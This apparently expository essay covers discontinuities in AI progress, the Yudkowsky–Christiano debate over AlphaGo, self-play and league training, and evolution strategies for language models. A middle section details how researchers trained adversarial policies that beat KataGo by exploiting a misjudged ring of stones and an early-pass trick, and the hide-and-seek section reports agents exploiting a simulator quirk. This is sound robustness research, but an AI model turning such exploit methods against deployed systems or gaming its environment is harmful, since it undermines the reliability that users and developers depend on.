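AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in technology by extending the earlier trend and counting how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now reached 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the advance came 95 years early. The project counts anything more than 10 years early as a substantial discontinuity. Of the 38 trends it studied, 20 had at least one, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

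Chess had no such sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest yearly gain, in 2008, was worth four years of progress, and part of it came from the association moving some programs to faster computers. Computing power also matters to the long-term trend. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an informal test using versions of Stockfish, attributes 30 to 50% of recent rating gains to it and the rest to better algorithms.

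AI Impacts has not published a similar study of Go. Its list of research ideas, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, calls a study of Go ratings adjusted for hardware particularly important. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the project has not investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity.

The available evidence suggests that Go programs passed the best players about when the earlier trend predicted. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, only one year too early. Progress slowed after that forecast, then picked up as other teams also adopted neural networks. Facebook's program Darkforest gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached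 an even higher rank.

The programs then went unusually far beyond human play. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700, close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. A year later, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above that version. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so a rise of that size would have taken about seven years. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since ratings from games between closely related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

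### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what caused the jump

AlphaGo became a test case in a 2021 debate between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects general AI to arrive suddenly, while Paul Christiano expects it to become steadily more useful over several years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favorite examples and the gradual improvement of chess programs among Christiano's.

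Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo used little new technology, yet broke the trend in Go. If so, a small technical change can have a very large effect, and earlier, weaker systems might give little warning of it.

Christiano replied that Go had been a neglected problem. Zen was mostly the work of one programmer, whereas Brundage counts 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's team. Christiano argued that one should expect rapid progress when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individuals. He thought such jumps much less likely in a field where many companies already spend heavily, because they will have found most of the easy improvements.

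Christiano also estimated the size of the jump. He first measured it in stones, the head start that a weaker Go player gets, and put DeepMind about six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected that someone could have chosen this unit in hindsight because it made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and redid the estimate with Elo ratings. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead. He subtracted a few years for hardware and inflated ratings, but his best guess overall was still about ten years.

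The ten-year figure came from the person arguing for gradual progress, and it is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. So the two men disagreed more about the cause of the jump than about its size. Christiano's explanation is well supported for the first AlphaGo, which had a bigger team and far more hardware than its rivals. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* also lists corporate sponsorship and cheap access to many processors among the reasons that Go programs improved.

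Investment explains less of AlphaGo Zero's strength, much of which came from a better network design. But money also pays for the researchers who find such designs and the experiments that test them. Separating the two causes would require a record of Go ratings against total spending. Christiano said he would want to make this comparison, and admitted that he did not know the history in much detail.

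### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but it published the method. In late 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source copy. He estimated that repeating AlphaGo Zero's training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to generate games on their own computers. Facebook also repeated the work with its own program, ELF OpenGo, which it trained on thousands of graphics chips for about two weeks.

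KataGo, which David Wu described in a 2019 paper, overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, about a fiftieth of the computing that ELF OpenGo used. One of Wu's changes was to run a full search on only some moves and a quick one on the rest, so that the program finished more games. Another was to have the network predict who would control each point on the board, which gave it much more to learn from in each game than the final result alone. Some of the reduction in computing came from techniques specific to Go, but Wu thought many of the other techniques could work on different problems.

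KataGo appeared less than two years after AlphaGo Zero. By then, a developer with a few dozen chips could train a superhuman Go program in under three weeks. But Wu and Pascutto both worked from DeepMind's published method, and would probably have needed much longer if the company had kept it secret.

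## When does competition between copies produce lasting progress?

Competition between copies produces lasting progress when learning to beat the latest copy also makes a program better against other opponents. In some games it doesn't, and each version can beat the one before even though the last is no better than the first. Researchers reduce this problem by training programs against many past or varied opponents, and self-play of this kind has reached professional level in several video games. But weaknesses remain even in very strong programs. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly trained opponents that play Go badly and still beat programs far stronger than any person.

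### Why a matched opponent teaches well

A simple formula shows how much it matters that opponents are well matched. If a program wins a fraction p of its games, the variance of its results is

p × (1 − p)

The variance of a game's result is 0.25 when the program wins half its games, about 0.01 when it wins 1% or 99% of them, and zero when it always wins or always loses. Variance matters because reinforcement learning compares won games with lost ones, which is impossible if every game ends the same way. Tree search gives a program more to learn from than the result alone, but the program still needs close games to learn which positions are winning.

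A fixed opponent is therefore useful only for a while. Once the learner is 800 Elo points ahead, it wins 99% of games and learns little from them. AlphaGo Zero gained thousands of points during training, so it would have needed a long series of opponents, each a little stronger than the last. Self-play supplies these opponents automatically and keeps the learner's win probability p near one half throughout.

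An opponent's difficulty can also depend on the environment, since one that is easy to beat on an open map may be hard to beat in a maze. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that therefore chooses the opponent and the environment together.

### How self-play can go round in circles

Rock, paper, scissors is a simple game in which competition between copies can fail to produce lasting progress. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns to beat the latest one. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who checked only those results would conclude that the program was steadily improving. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test could not have detected such a cycle, because it compared each new network only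 with the current best one.

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown described a solution he called fictitious play. Each new version learns the best reply to the average of all past versions, rather than to the latest one. In the table below, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If two replies are equally good, the program switches to the one it did not just play.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best possible average score against this mixture |
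|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 1/300 |

After three versions, for example, the average opponent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper averages 1/3 against this opponent because it beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors also averages 1/3, because it loses to rock and beats paper. As the number of versions grows, the mixture approaches one third of each move, and no strategy can beat that mixture on average.

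However, only the average play across versions settles down. The newest version still plays a single move and is as easy to beat as ever, so a developer who wants the benefit must keep old versions and mix them, or train one network to imitate the mixture.

### Measuring how beatable a policy is

A game is transitive if beating a stronger player means also beating everyone that player beats. It is cyclic if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most games have some of both. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows how to break a table of results into simple parts called disc games, in which each player i has two numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and

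probability that i beats j = σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If every v is 1, only the difference between uᵢ and uⱼ matters, so the part is fully transitive and the formula is Elo's on a different scale. Other values of v can produce cycles. Suppose we plot each player's pair of numbers as a point on a graph, with three players spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the center. The first player then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each about 70% of the time. Apart from borderline cases, a disc game is cyclic if the players surround the center of the graph and transitive if they don't. A single Elo rating per player cannot represent the cyclic parts, because all three players on the circle would get the same rating.

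Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent that knows exactly how it plays:

exploitability of π = (the highest average score any policy can get against π) − (the score with perfect play on both sides)

In rock, paper, scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. In a zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealized forms of self-play provably reach such an equilibrium. Real programs, however, find only approximate best replies and cannot practice against every strategy.

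Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, so researchers freeze the program and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to expect cycles to matter less as players improve. They hypothesized that a game's strategies, arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, form the shape of a spinning top, with the width at each level representing the number of cycles. There are few ways to play terribly or almost perfectly but many ways to be mediocre, and most of the cycles are in the wide middle. A program that trains against a large enough population of strategies can get through the middle because it has to beat all of them at once. The researchers proved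 that a wide class of games has this structure and found it in nine real games.

*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycles among players of medium strength. However, records of human games contain only strategies that people thought worth playing, so they provide little evidence of how a strong player would do against a strange opponent.

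### Training against the past

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal et al., 2017) describes an early OpenAI example of self-play with simulated bodies instead of board pieces. Jointed figures, some shaped like humans and some like four-legged ants, competed in a physics simulator at four games, including pushing each other out of a ring and blocking a runner. They learned to tackle, duck and fake without human demonstrations.

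The wrestlers did need some reward design, because a figure that cannot stand will never win by skill. The researchers first rewarded basic movement, then gradually replaced this with a reward for winning. They also found that training only against the latest opponent worked badly, because one side could get so far ahead early that the other never recovered. Choosing opponents at random from earlier versions worked better.

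OpenAI used the same idea on a much larger scale to train OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five players fight over a map they can only partly see, and a game usually lasts about 45 minutes. In training, the program played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played any challenger online and won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

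OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but people contributed a lot of knowledge in other ways. They wrote a detailed reward that gave credit for gaining gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings, because victory alone was too rare a signal. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and limited Dota to 17 of its 117 characters. Over ten months of training, the program played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. The training used about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. During those months, the developers changed the network and the game settings many times. When they then trained a new version from scratch with the final settings, it took two months and a fifth of the computing, and it beat the original 98% of the time. Much of the original computing therefore went into working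 out how to do the training.

### Training against a population

*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, with each agent playing about 450,000 games. The agents played in teams of two, trying to take the other team's flag while protecting their own, on maps that changed from game to game. Because their teammates and opponents also varied, an agent could not rely on one partner's habits.

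DeepMind's agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and did not learn from human games. Each agent had its own weights for how much reward it got from events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and training adjusted these weights by copying and mutating the more successful agents. In a tournament with 40 people, the agents reached a rating of about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. Two professional game testers then practiced against one pair of agents for 12 hours, and still won only a quarter of their games.

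AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, depended much more on people. StarCraft has a strong cyclic element. An early attack can beat a player who is investing in the economy, a solid defense can beat the early attack, and the player who invests can later overwhelm the one who spent heavily on defense. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals and colleagues described a league of agents with different jobs:

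- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, with more games against the ones that beat them most often.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. They did not have to be good against anyone else.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

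The league kept frozen copies of all these agents, so a main agent that forgot how to stop an old strategy would lose to it again and have to relearn the defense. When an exploiter won too few games, the league gave it easier opponents, chosen with weights proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the exploiter's probability of winning. This weighting favors evenly matched opponents, which are more useful for training.

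After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server with each race. DeepMind's tests also showed that the league was necessary, because ordinary self-play produced agents that had high Elo ratings but were more likely to lose to strategies that earlier versions could beat.

Before self-play, AlphaStar learned to imitate 971,000 human games, which by itself made it better than 84% of players. During self-play, the training penalized it for moving too far from human play and rewarded it for following the opening plans of human games. Random exploration would almost never find a sensible StarCraft opening, and the program did far worse without the human data. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that self-play can build on human knowledge, but weak evidence that it can replace it.

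### Can competition keep creating new problems?

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), by Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, argues that a learner becomes only as capable as its tasks require, so somebody has to keep inventing harder tasks. Learners in a group are part of each other's environment, so when one finds a better strategy, the rest face a new problem, and their solutions create another. The paper compares this with evolution, where predators and prey drive each other's development. It also recognizes that a group might keep cycling through the same strategies, so competition alone does not guarantee that anything new accumulates.

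The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker and colleagues described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders and seekers moved around a simulated area with boxes and ramps that they could push and lock in place. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first part of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

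The agents used no human examples and got no reward for touching objects, yet their behavior changed in stages:

| Approximate games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps away or lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelters |

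The seekers' last trick was to ride on top of boxes, which the researchers had not expected. It depended on a quirk of the simulator that let agents move a box while standing on it. The hiders eventually countered by locking all the boxes before building.

The sequence supports Leibo and colleagues, because nobody designed the individual problems. But it stopped once the hiders had locked everything the seekers could use. People had supplied the boxes, ramps and locks, which limited what the agents could invent.

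Another objection is that the skills mostly did not transfer outside the game. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulator, including counting objects and building from a plan. The agents did better than untrained ones on three of the five, but the gains were small. Results were more encouraging for wrestling, where a trained agent could stay upright in simulated wind it had never encountered. That is still far from learning a different game, and OpenAI Five could play only Dota and AlphaStar only StarCraft.

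Training on more games helps to some extent. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 small games in a shared simulated world. The agents could then play some new games in that world, including versions of hide-and-seek, without further training. They had become more general within the range of worlds that people had built for them. Competition can therefore produce a long series of new problems, but the environment determines what agents can learn from them.

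### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

A strong program may also have serious weaknesses in the game it was trained on. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat OpenAI's simulated figures. In the blocking game, one opponent won 86% of the time by falling over and lying in a strange position, which made the runner stumble. Tseng, McLean and colleagues note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the figures were not as good as people at these tasks, so it was possible that a more capable program would resist this kind of attack.

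Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest public Go program. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary much as AlphaZero trains, except that the adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the program's replies. It could give the network any position and see the output, but had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

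The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the exact scoring rules that computer programs use. These wins were partly a technicality, so the researchers blocked the trick and trained the adversary again.

The second adversary exploited a real error in how KataGo judges positions. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program doesn't defend it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

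This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it. It was trained with about 14% as much computing as KataGo, so it didn't win by training longer.

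People could learn the method too. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the method against several other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The weakness was therefore common among programs trained in this way.

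### Attempts to fix KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's creator, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with these rings. The old adversary soon lost almost every game, but researchers could train new adversaries against the improved program. Tseng and colleagues also tested two other defenses. The table includes figures from the two papers and from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the later work.

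| Defense | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

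The researchers put more effort into some adversaries than others, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Still, every program in the table lost a large share of its games while using enough search to play at a superhuman level.

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each old adversary more than 95% of the time, yet it lost to new ones that used slightly different rings of stones. Another adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 simulations with less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defense made attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

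KataGo used convolutional layers, which combine information from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that these layers might learn a local rule that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With heavy search, it reached the level of top professionals, but it had the same weakness. The likely cause is therefore the self-play training or something more general about neural networks.

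In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues got better results by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that started from positions already containing rings, the original adversary beat their mixed network 23.9% of the time and a convolutional network 70.4% of the time. But both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, and the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Earlier defenses had also done well against the original adversary, so this result doesn't show that the problem is solved.

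In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of known ring positions correctly, but that the fundamental problem is "still unsolved". Rings can vary in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how many moves each group needs to survive. Adding training examples covers most combinations but always leaves some out. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need many of each variation.

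KataGo switched its main training run to transformer networks in August 2026, and its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient. The developers have not announced any tests of these networks against newly trained adversaries. Using a pure transformer did not remove the weakness in 2024, so greater strength alone is not a good reason to expect that the weakness is gone.

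A more recent defeat of KataGo has a different explanation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. In the deciding game, a calm contest over territory, Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The result indicates how large a head start a top professional needs against KataGo, and does not suggest that KataGo is weaker than people in an even game.

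### Why average strength does not protect a program

An Elo rating measures how well a program does on average against the opponents it happens to meet. Its worst case is its result against whichever opponent is best at beating it:

average strength = the sum, over all opponents j, of (how often the program meets j) × (its chance of beating j)

worst-case strength = its lowest chance of beating any j

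In a purely transitive game, the strongest opponent is the one most likely to beat a program, so a program with a very high rating rarely loses to weak players. If the game has cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the opponent most likely to beat the program may be one that is weak against everyone else.

Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position, which comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. This weakness lowers its win rate by 0.001 percentage points. KataGo's training project has recorded about 2.1 million games for its ratings. About 21 of them would include this position, far too few to affect the rating noticeably. An adversary that can nearly always create the position will still win nearly every game.

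Self-play is also poor at finding such mistakes because both players are copies that make the same ones. If the network rates a ring as safe, the player who owns it won't defend it and the opponent won't try to capture it. The game then ends as the network predicted, and training reinforces the error. More search helps only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because until then it relies on the same network.

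*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found related failures in two small games where the researchers knew the perfect move in every position. Early errors affected which positions the program practiced, and in one game the standard method failed badly. The paper notes that "superhuman play is not the same as perfect play". Two small games are limited evidence about large ones, but the results show that self-play does not always correct its own mistakes, even in simple games.

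The Go results also weaken the spinning-top argument. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go programs ever built. Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem may still be true of Go, but if so, the wide middle of the spinning top reaches much higher than people had assumed, and a program might need an impractically large population to get past it.

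Wang and colleagues suggest that populations such as AlphaStar's league may still be more robust than ordinary self-play, though these populations need more computing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training made programs that play the fighting game Street Fighter harder for a specially trained opponent to beat. People could still defeat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

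## What does evolutionary training add, and what does it cost?

Evolutionary training needs only a score for each attempt, so it can improve things that gradient descent cannot, such as program code or the settings of a training run. But a single score gives little information about what to change, so the method usually needs many attempts. Since 2025, researchers have used it to adjust the weights of large language models and to improve programs that language models write. These successes relied on a good starting point and on people who could define a reliable score, which weakens the comparison some forecasters draw with biological evolution.

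### Variation, scoring and selection

In one round of evolutionary training, a researcher might copy a network 100 times, add small random numbers to each copy's weights, have each copy play 20 games, and make the next 100 copies from the ten that won most often.

Where gradient descent works, it learns more from each attempt than evolutionary training does. Evolutionary training gives each network a single score, which doesn't show which of the random changes helped. Identifying those changes requires comparing many copies.

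### The evolution-strategies estimate

Evolution strategies are evolutionary methods for long lists of numbers, such as a network's weights. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one changed copy and kept the better of the two. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested at OpenAI, every copy contributes to the next set of weights:

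new θ = θ + α × (1/nσ) × (the sum of Fᵢεᵢ over all n copies)

Here θ is the current list of weights, α is the step size, and εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. Copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes, and Fᵢ is its score. Researchers usually adjust the scores first, for example by subtracting the average, so that a change with a below-average score moves the weights in the opposite direction.

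Suppose a network has only two weights, 1 and 2, and σ is 0.1. Three copies get these scores:

| Copy | Random numbers ε | Weights tested | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 7 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2.0) | 3 | −2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (1.0, 2.1) | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying each ε by its adjusted score and adding the results gives (4, −2). Dividing by nσ, which is 0.3, gives an estimated slope of (13.3, −6.7). If α is 0.01, the new weights are about 1.13 and 1.93.

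These scores fit a rule in which raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 2 points and the second weight has no effect, so the true slope is (20, 0). The estimate correctly raises the first weight, but it also lowers the second, only because the best copy happened to have a lower second weight. With more copies, such accidents would tend to cancel out.

### Why it needs many trials but little time

The number of copies needed grows with the number of weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for d weights and N random directions, assuming that the score changes in a straight line with the weights and that each direction is tried both forward and backward:

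expected squared error = (d + 1)/N × (the squared length of the true slope)

A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so it would take about that many directions to make the typical error as small as the slope.

Real problems are often easier than the number of weights suggests. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a model two copies of every input doubles its weights without making the task any harder. On most Atari games, their evolution strategies matched A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data. Each trial took about a third as much computing, because evolution strategies don't calculate gradients.

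The method runs well in parallel because the copies don't need to communicate while they are being tested. If all the machines have each other's random seeds, each can recreate the others' changes and needs to receive only their scores. Gradient methods usually have to exchange a number for every weight. Salimans and colleagues took 10 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, using 1,440 parallel workers. On Atari, an hour of training gave better results than a day of A3C on 23 games and worse results on 28, with about the same amount of computing. As with AlphaZero, training time was short mostly because many machines ran at once.

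Evolution strategies have the clearest advantage in long tasks where actions have delayed effects. Ordinary reinforcement learning varies individual actions, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy changes the weights once, before the task begins, so the length of the task doesn't add noise in this way.

### Evolving the weights of language models

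In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 copies at each step. Until then, most researchers had assumed that language models had too many weights for this method. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and a program checked the answers. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models.

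In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried the same task on two of the same models and found that GRPO performed better.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
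| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's results vary much more between the studies than those of evolution strategies, so the advantage first reported for evolution strategies probably depended a lot on how each team set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. Evolution strategies still have the practical benefit of needing much less memory than methods that store gradients.

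Evolution strategies may also make a model forget what it already knows. When Abdi and colleagues kept training the Qwen model with them, its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test, fell by about 10%, even after it had stopped improving at the new task. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. The researchers measured forgetting on only one older task, so it is uncertain how much the model forgets on others.

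### How 30 copies can be enough

A population of 30 seems hopelessly small for billions of weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain the result by splitting each step into movement along the true slope and movement sideways. If the score changes in a straight line with the weights, then on average

movement along the slope = α

movement sideways = α × √((d − 1)/N)

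With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does along the slope. It still improves if the sideways movement does less harm than the movement along the slope does good. Averaging 30 copies makes this more likely because it cuts the sideways distance by a factor of about 5.5 compared with following one copy. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, it falls by a factor of 30.

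In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, a 7-billion-weight model kept getting better at small Sudoku puzzles even though, for most of its training, all 30 of its randomly changed copies did worse than the model they came from. Random changes to so many weights all have nearly the same total size, so they do roughly the same amount of harm, but the differences in the copies' scores still indicate which directions are better. A method that kept only copies better than their parent would have stopped improving. When the researchers took a small step toward the best copy alone, the model improved, but less than when they averaged all 30.

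The model's earlier training matters too. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to small models almost never produce a copy that is good at a particular task, while changes to large, well-trained models often do. It also reports that choosing the best of these copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard training methods. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with half a billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving, whereas two larger models did nearly as well with 16 as with 64. Small populations therefore seem to work because the model has already done most of its learning through gradient descent on human text.

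How scores are adjusted can matter as much as the number of copies. With two copies, a common adjustment turns any difference in score, however small, into +1 and −1. Cho and Han (2026) removed that adjustment in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* and got improvements with just two copies, though they don't claim that two will always be enough.

Training a language model from scratch takes far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,048,576 copies. They made this practical by building the changes to each layer from two short lists of numbers, so a 4,096-by-4,096 layer needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. Their method, EGGROLL, was about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that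 the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the expected squared error for a layer of that size.

The resulting model used only whole-number arithmetic, which is difficult to combine with gradient descent. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent (lower is better). This shows that evolution can train a language model from random weights, but not that it is the better method, because the two models had different designs and the second used a basic form of gradient descent.

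### Coevolution

In coevolution, a copy's score depends on rivals that are evolving too. Danny Hillis used this in 1990 to design sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons, swapping any two that are in the wrong order. The best known network for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. Hillis's evolutionary search without coevolution found none with fewer than 65.

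He then evolved a second population made up of test cases, which scored well when the networks failed to sort them. As the networks improved, the tests shifted to sequences the networks still got wrong, and the search found a network with 61 comparisons. The evolving tests also saved computation because they concentrated on difficult sequences, whereas a full check of one network requires all 65,536 possible sequences of sixteen zeros and ones. However, Hillis made the search easier by fixing the first 32 comparisons to match those of the record network.

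In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the networks that controlled them. Two creatures at a time competed for a cube, and each one's score was

1 + (rival's distance from the cube − own distance) / (the sum of the two distances)

A creature could gain by reaching the cube or by keeping its rival away. Some creatures evolved arms that wrapped around the cube, while others pushed their opponent aside or covered the cube with their bodies. Sims designed none of these strategies, though he supplied the blocks, the physics and the contest. Coevolution can also cycle through the same strategies, for the same reasons as self-play.

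### Population-based training and POET

Population-based training combines evolution with gradient descent. Several networks train by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the size of its training steps. From time to time, the training program replaces the weights and settings of weak networks with those of strong ones, then changes the copied settings, typically multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. DeepMind used this approach for its Capture the Flag agents.

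*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied population-based training to groups of eight language models. In most experiments, each model trained on four graphics chips for 66 hours, which comes to about 2,100 chip-hours per group. On all four sets of tasks, the group had higher average test scores than eight models trained separately with the same total computing. When the researchers deliberately started with poor settings, the separate models lost their early gains, but the group found better settings and kept improving.

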